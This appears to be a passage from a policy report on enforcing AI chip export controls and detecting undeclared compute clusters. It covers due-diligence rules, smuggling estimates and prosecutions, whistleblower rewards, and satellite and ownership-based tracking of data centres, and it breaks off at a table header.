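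So a seller can't rely on a buyer's address in Kuala Lumpur alone. It has to trace the buyer's ownership up to the ultimate parent, and whether sellers do this may matter a great deal. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters source in the chip supply chain who thought that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to Chinese companies' foreign units during the year of confusion. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter.

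The guidance left a similar doubt about chip factories, because the Foundry Due Diligence Rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement that had first appeared in the Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule, which BIS issued as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), requires a factory to presume that any chip made with sufficiently fine features is a restricted AI chip, unless it can show otherwise in one of several permitted ways. An ordinary seller, by contrast, may go ahead unless something looks wrong.

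On 6 August 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the head of BIS asking the bureau to confirm that the foundry rule still applied. He worried that TSMC or another factory might otherwise accept a front company's description of its own chips, as he said TSMC had done before the rule existed. He suggested that BIS either issue guidance like that of 31 May or formally repeal the Diffusion Rule and write a separate licence requirement for factories. He also asked for a staff briefing by the end of August on BIS's plans and any diversion it had found.

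BIS broadly took the second course. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, repeals the Diffusion Rule, keeps the presumption about chips from factories and gives some designers fewer ways to overcome it. Moolenaar called the rule "an important step" in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement published by the House Select Committee on China.

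The November rule also changes what sellers must ask about data centres. Before the rule, US law generally did not stop a foreign data centre from renting chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them, as the law firm Wiley Rein describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will supply such customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. The threshold equals about 758 H100s, or 47 times the draft agreement's limit.

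Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the control also applies if a data centre starts providing this access after the sale, and that it binds whoever has the chips at that point. BIS has thus written a rule about aggregation, but the rule applies to what a data centre supplies to particular customers. The operator of a large data centre knows its own network, whereas distributors have no comparable knowledge of a small buyer's premises.

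Finally, the rule requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusual risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. BIS should therefore receive either an application or a report for most lawful sales of advanced AI chips there, but it has no such record of sales inside the United States.

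### What a seller sees, from first enquiry to resale

Before taking an order, a seller can look up when the customer was incorporated, who its directors are and what it does. An order for fifty servers from a property company is much less plausible than an order for one server from an established engineering firm that runs simulations. The seller can also compare the order with its own past sales to that customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends software that searches company filings for hidden owners.

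The networking equipment in an order may show that the customer plans to link the server to others. The eight chips in an H100 server communicate through connections inside the machine, so a buyer with only one server has little use for a fast switch. If an order for one server includes a switch and cables for four, the seller should ask where the other three are. This is one of the few clues that bear directly on aggregation, but it is not among BIS's eleven signs. A careful buyer can avoid revealing it by getting the network equipment from another supplier, perhaps second-hand.

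Morrison Foerster warns about payments from a company that appears nowhere else in the paperwork, and about new companies that start making very large payments soon after the rules change. If one parent company paid for several subsidiaries' servers, the payments would link the purchases, but only a seller or bank that handled more than one payment would see the link.

At delivery, the seller or its carrier learns whether the address is a real workplace. For a large order, the seller can also ask about power and cooling, and refuse to ship if the building clearly could not run the machines. This check is much less useful for small orders, because an H100 server needs only about 10 kilowatts. Many commercial buildings can supply that, and any rented space in a data centre can run three such servers.

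After installation, sellers learn about a customer's cluster mostly from support requests. A customer trying to connect three servers may send a technician error logs that list all three, or make a warranty claim for a server bought from another dealer. The server maker is more likely than the distributor to receive these requests. It may have no record of the cluster if the servers are of different brands or if the owner never asks for support.

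The seller usually does not know what the customer has bought elsewhere or whether the customer later resells the chips, and a second-hand buyer has made no commitments to the original seller. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends using customer checks to screen buyers before export, but considers them unsuitable for continuous monitoring.

### Three ordinary sales

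Suppose one investor owns an engineering consultancy, an animation studio and a small software company, all in the same city. Each company is ten years old and has a website, an office and paying customers. In the same spring, each buys one eight-chip H100 server from a different distributor and pays from its own account.

| Seller | Buyer | Stated use | Chips in the seller's file |
|---|---|---|---|
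| Distributor A | Engineering consultancy | Simulating airflow | 8 |
| Distributor B | Animation studio | Generating video | 8 |
| Distributor C | Software company | Running a customer-service model | 8 |

All three distributors follow BIS's advice. They collect business licences and signed statements, check the addresses and find nobody on a blacklist. The one warning sign is that none of the buyers had AI chips before October 2022. But the same is true of most small companies, and each buyer can truthfully explain why it wants a server now, so the distributors have no reason to refuse. In June the investor moves the three servers into the consultancy's basement and connects them, creating a covered cluster of 24 H100-equivalents under the draft agreement.

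More careful checks by any one distributor would not have prevented this. Distributor B might have discovered that the studio's owner also had a consultancy, but it would not have known that the consultancy had bought a server. If the servers came from three different makers, no maker knew the total either, and Nvidia may never have learned the buyers' names.

Even after the three files are combined, the total of 24 chips appears only when someone groups the sales by ultimate owner. A list sorted by company would still show three buyers with eight chips each, and one sorted by address would show three offices. In BIS's suggested customer statement, the buyer says where its parent company has its headquarters, which does not help if the owner is a person. To detect aggregation, a record would need to include the names of the people who control each buyer, the date, the installation address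 and the number and type of chips.

Even then, a total of 24 would not prove that the servers formed a cluster, since they might be in three separate offices with no link between them. Universities and hospital groups would routinely exceed sixteen because separate departments buy their own machines. Someone would have to call the owner, ask where the servers were, and visit if the answer was unconvincing. This would still be far easier than searching the whole city for servers.

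The investor could also recruit buyers with no visible connection to each other. This is easy for three servers but gets harder as the cluster grows. If each company bought no more than two servers, acquiring a thousand H100s would take 63 apparently unrelated companies, each with a plausible business and someone willing to sign a false statement.

A simpler measure would be to ask every buyer how many AI chips it and its affiliates already have. BIS does not suggest this question, though adding it would take almost no effort. The answers would reveal clusters that honest customers had not realised they had to declare, and a dishonest customer would have to lie in writing. But no seller could check the answer from its own files. Detecting a lie from sales records alone requires comparing the records of different sellers.

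### Notifying each transfer

BIS came close to creating a shared record of this kind in the Diffusion Rule. The rule let sellers export small quantities to most countries without a licence, up to about 1,700 H100s per recipient each year. According to a summary on the legal website JD Supra, the recipient had to sign a certification and notify BIS on reaching the annual limit. The certification had to reach BIS within thirty days of the export. Shipments of roughly 200 H100s or more required advance notice. The annual limit applied to the recipient's total from all sellers, so BIS would have needed to add up separate purchases to enforce it. BIS never did so, because it abandoned the rule before the compliance date.

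In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of controlled AI chips. Sellers would not have to wait for permission. The notices are meant to let officials track chips after they leave the United States, which CNAS considers necessary because smugglers often use shell companies and several distributors.

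Exporters already report most shipments of this value, including the name of the foreign recipient, through the government's electronic customs system. The proposal would mainly add reports of later resales. If a distributor in Singapore sold a server to a local firm, and that firm sold it to another a year later, BIS would receive a notice each time. Someone who intended to break the law would send no notice, but an inspector who found the server with anyone other than the last reported owner would have evidence of a violation and the name of the person to question.

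CNAS designed the proposal for chips abroad, so it would not cover the investor's three purchases if the city were in Ohio. To apply it to the draft agreement, a government would have to extend it to domestic sales, probably through new legislation, and find a way to group related buyers. Unlike a full registry, the notices would not cover chips that people already own until those chips changed hands.

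### Cost and confidentiality

Companies find the existing checks burdensome. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) says that BIS is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposes steps to keep compliance manageable. Lawyers also worry about fairness. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) says that the 2025 guidance on AI training threatens to punish parties who lack the required knowledge. A small reseller with no legal department could reasonably fear that each additional form increases its risk of making a punishable mistake.

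The direct cost of a notice should be small for new servers. If each notice took $200 of staff time, it would add less than 0.1% to the price of a $280,000 server but 5% to the price of an old $4,000 chip, which is a good reason to exempt the smallest sales. Following up suspicious totals would probably cost more than the notices. A computer can add up purchases by owner, but staff would have to decide which totals deserve a visit, and much of the follow-up work would fall on BIS. CNAS put the bureau's budget at $191 million in 2025. Congress has since raised it by 23%, and the administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says even that sum is unlikely to close the gap in resources.

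Confidentiality is the harder problem. A distributor's customer list is among its most valuable assets. The distributor would not want rivals to see the list, and it might be just as reluctant to give it to a chip maker that could then sell to those customers directly. Competing sellers that exchanged details of their sales could also break competition law.

Having sellers report to the government, without seeing each other's entries, would answer most of this objection. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already requires the Commerce Department to keep licence applications and related information from the public in most circumstances, and Congress could give notices of transfers the same protection. This arrangement would also answer part of the lawyers' complaint, because a distributor who could look up a customer's total would arguably have "knowledge" of a violation and be liable for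 missing it. If only officials could see the total, they would be responsible for acting on it.

A central list of who owns AI chips, and where, would attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. Deleting entries after a year would limit the damage from a leak, but a buyer could then purchase one server every thirteen months without the list ever showing more than one. Chips stay useful for several years, so the list would have to keep entries for about that long, and a government would have to protect it accordingly.

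## Chip-smuggling cases and what exposed them

Sellers have had to screen buyers of advanced AI chips since October 2022, but Chinese buyers have still obtained several hundred thousand chips that American law was meant to keep from them. In each sale, either the seller's checks failed or someone diverted the chips afterward. Smuggling is therefore the best available evidence of how much reasonable-efforts monitoring misses. The cases also help show whether records, inspections or informants are more likely to reveal hidden chips.

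### How many chips got past the sellers

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Emily Tavenner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner does not name the source, but the number is consistent with the central estimate of 466,000 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Many of those 466,000 chips were Blackwells, which are faster than the H100, so together they equal about 660,000 H100s, or roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

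*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, has a similar-looking figure of 452,000, but in H100-equivalents. The conversion uses each chip's 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI's does. The table gives the three main estimates as Epoch AI compares them, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Years | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
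| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected CNAS's 2024 figure into 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for half of its own model. Epoch AI's figure covers only hardware physically moved into China, not chips abroad that Chinese companies rent.

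Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling from both the supply and demand sides. For the supply-side estimate, it added up the publicly alleged cases, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of the diverted chips have come to light, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

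Epoch AI had to assume how much smuggling goes unnoticed, so this half of the model can't be used to estimate it. The other half avoids that assumption by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024. Epoch AI allowed for 38 to 150 that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added about a fifth for buyers who avoid dealers. This gave an estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

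Dealers' advertisements provide a rough check. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they don't yet have, and more than one dealer can advertise the same chips.

Customs records are a better check because smugglers have less influence over both the importing and exporting countries' records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia but doesn't prove it, since the two customs services can also classify goods differently or attribute them to different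 countries.

None of these estimates gives a failure rate for seller checks. Calculating one would require knowing how many smugglers the sellers turned away, and Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed. Few failed attempts are public. In one case, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with attempting to order 750 servers, worth $170 million, through front companies in Thailand.

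The estimates bear on Scher and colleagues' expectation that few loose chips will be unaccounted for. A 3% leak is a small share, but it would amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nearly 39,000 clusters of seventeen. Most smuggled chips are probably in much larger clusters. A senior American official told Reuters in February 2026 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek possessed banned Blackwell chips, probably clustered at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. An earlier news report had put their number at several thousand.

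### The Super Micro servers

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American company. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the company's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The following account comes from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, and most of it is still an allegation.

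A company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Liaw and Chang allegedly told its executives what to order and helped them prepare documents that named Company-1 as the final user. A logistics firm then repacked the servers and sent many of them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion worth of servers contained about 80,000 chips.

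Besides collecting signed statements, Super Micro sent compliance staff in August 2025 to audit the warehouses where Company-1 was supposed to be keeping the servers. The defendants had allegedly filled the warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas, and later prepared some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector can't tell a replica from a working server by counting boxes and reading serial numbers, but switching on a random sample would have exposed the replicas.

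The prosecutors do not say what first made investigators suspicious. Their evidence includes surveillance footage of Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, and encrypted messages between the defendants. Investigators can get such evidence only once they know whom to investigate.

The size of Company-1's orders was, in principle, an earlier clue. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, Company-1 did not have the capacity to store or use the number of servers it was buying. This closely resembles one of BIS's warning signs, a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space. The people handling the sale were allegedly part of the scheme, so they had no interest in acting on this clue. An official could have checked without relying on them, by comparing Company-1's orders with the size of its data centres. BIS did put a hold on shipments to Company-1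 long before the charges became public.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who they say paid for servers and coordinated their shipment to China. Liaw was then awaiting trial, and Shao and Chang were at large, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

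### Megaspeed and the 50,000 missing chips

Shao was allegedly buying for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers. The new indictment appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Megaspeed had been one of Nvidia's biggest customers in the region. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025.

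The American inquiry into Megaspeed began in May 2024, and a year later the government formally asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. Nvidia itself became suspicious after a site visit. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that Megaspeed had been unwilling to let Nvidia's compliance staff look inside some boxes. Huang said Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-ship list in July 2025 (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*), though a company spokesman has given the date as June.

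The strongest public evidence came from comparing trade records with Nvidia's site inspections. Trade records showed that Megaspeed had obtained 136,000 chips, but Nvidia's inspectors found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had found the missing hardware in additional warehouses, but it didn't say how many chips were there. Nvidia also told the government it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 chips was diverted, which seems right while the count is still disputed.

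The no-ship list did not end the imports. Malaysian trade records found by Bloomberg show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). Bloomberg also found that Nvidia, in figures it gave American officials, had undercounted the chips Megaspeed bought through Nvidia's hardware partners by 50,000. Nvidia evidently didn't have a complete record of what its partners had delivered to one of its largest customers, and it is unlikely to know more about a buyer of three servers.

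On 23 November 2026, thirty months after the inquiry began, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to sell to anyone on the list and will usually not get one. Four government departments had reportedly wanted the listing for months (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). The Justice Department also has a criminal inquiry open. The December charges are against three individuals, not the company.

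The link between Shao and Megaspeed also means that Epoch AI may have counted some servers twice in its list of alleged diversions. It treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases because they seemed to involve different suppliers. Together they make up nearly nine-tenths of the computing power on the list. If the entire Megaspeed entry duplicates the Super Micro entry, the total would fall from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000.

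### Four chips in a public tender

We can learn little from smuggling cases on this scale about a buyer who wants twenty chips. A better comparison is the set of purchases documented by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks from public records. In its September 2026 report "Covert Compute", C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost about $1.7 million in total, or about $30,000 each.

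C4ADS found purchases of restricted chips by reading the tenders and contract awards that Chinese public institutions publish, some of which list hardware by model. One contract was for four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. The buyer, a state research institute, said it needed them for a communications platform. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that restricted chips were often a few lines in a large order for many products, which made them easy to overlook.

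Detecting a purchase this small is impressive. Four A100s are worth about 1.3 H100-equivalents, just above the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring sales. But it took a lot of reading. C4ADS reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents for an earlier investigation with the New York Times. The detection worked only because the buyers were public bodies that had to publish what they bought. Private companies have no such duty, so an authority would have to require their sellers to report the same information.

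The contracts are also limited evidence of smuggling. An A100 that changed hands in Beijing in 2025 could have entered China lawfully before October 2022. A contract also doesn't show that the supplier delivered the chips. No publicly known prosecution has followed from these purchases, and selling restricted chips is not a crime inside China. C4ADS thinks its count is almost certainly too low, because it covers about six months and includes only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

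C4ADS also searched customs data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or an average of about $268,000 per shipment, which is slightly less than the price of one eight-chip H100 server. Public trade data can therefore reveal the movement of a single server if it crosses a border and somebody declares it accurately enough for it to be recognised.

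### Trackers and the size of a case

BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips, companies' self-disclosures, and checks on users abroad. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had also secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to end up in China.

A tracker can provide very good evidence because it follows the goods and doesn't rely on paperwork. But investigators have to choose the shipment and get access to it before delivery, so they need some other reason to suspect it first. A tracker would be useful against a buyer who had already bought two servers from different dealers and had just ordered a third. However, police in the United States would generally need a warrant to track a private buyer's property, and three lawful purchases are weak grounds for one.

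The other prosecutions involve less hardware than the Super Micro case but still far more than the clusters at issue here. John Moolenaar's House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party listed several of them in the spring of 2026. One is Operation Gatekeeper, which involved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. One defendant had pleaded guilty, and prosecutors had charged two others. Another case concerns ALX Solutions, a California company that allegedly made at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. Its payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China that were not the stated users, which a bank could see more easily than a chip maker could. In the autumn of 2026, federal authorities arrested the owner of another California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M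 In Servers To China*.

The smallest prosecution on Epoch AI's list involved 400 A100s, which a property company in Florida allegedly helped to export. These equal about 126 H100s, eight times the draft agreement's limit for an undeclared cluster. Epoch AI also lists two smaller cases, of six and sixty A100s, but these were reported by journalists who interviewed people in the trade. So far the public record contains no American prosecution for smuggling only as many AI chips as three servers would hold. This may be because investigators with limited budgets pursue the largest schemes, or because they never hear about the small ones.

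A large order can also trigger a check automatically, but the check may fail. A broker known as William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to see the equipment installed, but Epoch AI still counts its 2,400 chips as smuggled.

### Whether informants can replace records

Scher and colleagues decided against a full registry partly because they expected whistleblowers to help reveal new clusters. The smuggling cases only modestly support that expectation. Public accounts of the Super Micro, Megaspeed and C4ADS investigations do not credit an informant with starting any of them, though an agency with a good source would have good reason not to disclose it.

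The Super Micro scheme required people to make thousands of replica servers, move them and set them up, while others repacked the real ones. Many people must have seen something odd, yet the scheme allegedly ran from 2024 until at least the summer of 2025. Some of them may have reported it, but the case suggests that having many witnesses does not guarantee a prompt report, particularly if they are paid by the people they would have to report or are in countries where they have broken no law.

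The asylum and other protections in Article X of the draft matter most to a scientist in a secret government project, who risks prison or worse. A technician who helps a small company install a server risks much less, but also has little to gain from reporting it.

Paying informants could change that. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025 to reward people who report violations of the export rules. As introduced, the bill would have BIS pay an informant 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, from a fund supplied by those fines. It would also forbid employers to retaliate. The bill was not among the six that the House Select Committee urged Congress to pass in the spring of 2026.

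The bill is modelled on the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Since 2011 the SEC has offered informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. By the end of its 2024 fiscal year it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each. Most recipients had worked at the companies they reported.

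Rewards on this scale attract many tips. The SEC received 24,980 in fiscal 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and paid 47 informants that year. Excluding those two people's tips, it made about one payment for every 230 tips, although most of the payments were for tips from earlier years. BIS would need enough staff to read a similar number of tips, and it already has trouble enforcing the rules with the staff it has.

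The number of tips doesn't show how many violations go unreported. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, comes closer to measuring this. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, before the SEC's programme existed, and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17% of them. In health care, where an informant could often claim part of the money the government recovered, the employees' share was 41%, compared with 14% in other industries.

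This is good evidence that rewards work, and that promising protection without money would lose much of the benefit. But even in health care, most of the known frauds came to light in some other way, and the study could not include frauds that remained secret. All these companies also kept accounts, paid auditors and had many employees, so the informants' success does not show that informants could replace an extensive system of records.

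Getting a tip about a cluster is the difficult part, because confirming one takes much less paperwork than confirming a tip about fraud. An inspector who receives an address can go there and count the chips, whereas an SEC investigator may need years of documents to prove that a company lied.

The chance that someone reports an illegal cluster depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows that a cluster is illegal has a one-in-twenty chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If fifty people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If only two know, it is just under 10%. The one-in-twenty figure is invented and real conspirators influence each other, but most reasonable changes to these assumptions would still leave a large gap. Fifty people might well know that a cluster of a thousand H100s is illegal, since it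 has 125 servers and needs regular repairs. The investor who moved three servers into a basement might have needed one technician.

A reward could still be large enough to interest that technician. American export law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. If a government applied the same formula to three undeclared servers worth $840,000, the fine could reach $1.68 million, and an informant could receive between $168,000 and $504,000. Under rules copied from the SEC, however, the informant would receive nothing if the fine came to less than $1 million. A programme meant for small clusters should have a lower minimum, or a fixed payment for each confirmed cluster. Because three servers in a basement do not look illegal, its organisers would also have to tell electricians, movers and data-centre staff what to look for.

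Informants can probably make up for missing records when a cluster is large, so Scher and colleagues' expectation is reasonable in those cases. For clusters of seventeen to perhaps a hundred chips, the evidence supports their low rating of whistleblower programmes more than their reliance on such programmes.

### Smuggling and domestic clusters

Domestic detection may be harder than the smuggling cases suggest. A chip that crosses a border usually passes through two customs services, a carrier and a freight agent, and much of the best evidence in these cases came from comparing their records. Driving a server across town creates none of these records. Smuggled chips also sell for perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which supports a visible market of dealers whom journalists can call. Buyers who can get H100 servers lawfully don't need that market, so watching it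 would not reveal them.

In other respects domestic detection should be easier. Smugglers break the law from the first order, so they give false names, uses and addresses throughout. The investor with three companies had nothing to hide when buying the servers, so the invoices were accurate. If a government collects records of lawful domestic sales, they may therefore be more reliable than export records. Domestic authorities can also demand documents and get search warrants. American investigators need the local government's help in Malaysia or Singapore, and they can expect no help from the Chinese government.

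Because the purchases are lawful, investigators also lack their usual starting point, which is evidence of a crime, such as a tracked server on its way to Hong Kong. An official might suspect that the owner of three servers in three offices plans to combine them, but the servers alone would not be evidence of a crime. Staff at the animation studio might notice that their server was gone, but they would have no violation to report, since companies often move or sell equipment. A government could make it an offence to buy chips with intent to form an undeclared cluster, but it could rarely prove that intent beforehand. In most cases, there would be nothing to punish or usefully report until the third server arrived in the basement.

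## Searching for clusters by satellite, electricity use and ownership records

Sales records and informants help only if somebody noticed a purchase or an installation, but an authority can also look for the cluster itself. AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a large cluster needs a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment, which people outside the building can see or measure. Alternatively, the authority can count the chips that the industry has sold and subtract those with known owners to find how many are unaccounted for. Epoch AI has tried both approaches for the whole world using public information.

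### How Epoch AI finds data centres

The search usually starts with a written clue, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. For example, a New York Times report alerted Epoch AI's researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon data centre in Indiana. The researchers also found some sites by accident, coming across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta one in Ohio.

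In satellite images, a data centre can look much like a warehouse. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for a combination of cooling units with large fans on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Permit applications can provide details that the images don't show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so in the United States the owner normally needs an air-quality permit. The application lists the number and size of the generators, and may also include blueprints and the owner's name.

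Epoch AI then estimates the site's power from its cooling equipment. It used specifications for hundreds of products to model how much heat a unit can remove, given its type and the number and size of its fans. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, the model gives 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit works out at about 212 megawatts. Other estimates were 77% to 118% of the figures Epoch AI checked them against, though it had used the same figures to tune the model. Misidentifying the equipment can also cause large errors. Epoch AI once estimated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

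Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from its power estimate and the types of chip the site probably contains. If nobody has disclosed the types, Epoch AI assumes that the owner installed whatever chips it was buying a few months earlier.

Even some large sites are hard to assess from satellite images. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans on the outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects to miss sites that no news story or database mentions, and it thinks the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power. A government could also buy commercial research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a similar model that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells to companies for purposes such as forecasting and tracking construction.

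### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Epoch AI estimates chip ownership mainly by dividing revenue among buyers. Nvidia has said roughly half its data-centre revenue comes from a few very large cloud companies, and financial analysts have estimated how much each of them buys. Epoch AI combines these estimates, compares them with the companies' capital spending, and converts the revenue into chips. For example, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft. It also adds 3% to 6% to the biggest customers' chip counts because they pay less per chip.

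Epoch AI uses different methods for other owners. For CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, it uses the company's statement to investors that it had 250,000 chips at the end of 2024. It estimates xAI's chips from the estimated capacity of the company's data centres in Memphis. It assigns all of Google's own chips to Google and all of Huawei's to Chinese customers as a group, and puts the remaining chips in a category called "Other".

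These methods can show roughly how many chips Microsoft has, but they can't identify any particular chip or the building it is in. Nobody has followed the chips from the factory to their owners. An authority that found an H100 in a basement could not use these figures to find out who bought it.

### How many chips have a known owner or location

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to test how many of the world's AI chips an outsider could account for. Of 20.2 million chips, they counted 15.7 million (78%) as traced to an owning company. Only about 3 million (15%) were in facilities that Epoch AI had identified. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named company, about 1.12 million were attributed to China and 3.36 million to everyone else.

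More locations have since become known. In September 2026 Epoch AI's database covered 44% of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites, according to *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Data centers* reports 99 sites by the end of November, and on 3 December Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%. The 90% range is wide, from 30% to 79%, because both the computing power at the sites and the world total are estimates. These percentages are shares of computing power, while Koopmanschap and Barten's 15% is a share of chips. Large new sites tend to have faster chips, so part of the apparent rise in coverage probably comes from the change of measure.

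The ownership figures are less complete for small buyers than for large ones. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone has about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. But Epoch AI has no full breakdown by owner for roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips.

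A company's nationality also doesn't show where its chips are. In October 2026, Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of where chips are located, based on customs records. Its *AI chips* puts 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. These shares would be more useful than a list of owners to a government planning a domestic search, but they only give the country.

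All this progress concerns very large sites. The smallest in the database have a capacity of just under 50 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that each H100 and its supporting equipment use 1,472 watts, so 50 megawatts would supply about 34,000 H100s, more than two thousand times the draft agreement's limit of sixteen.

### From 100,000 chips to a shipping container

Koopmanschap and Barten compared clusters of several sizes with the ordinary buildings around them to find out where physical detection stops working. They assume that each H100-equivalent draws about one kilowatt. The table summarises their findings, except for the entries for 100,000 H100-equivalents, which are scaled up from their power and floor area figures and use Epoch AI's database for comparison.

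| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Building | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
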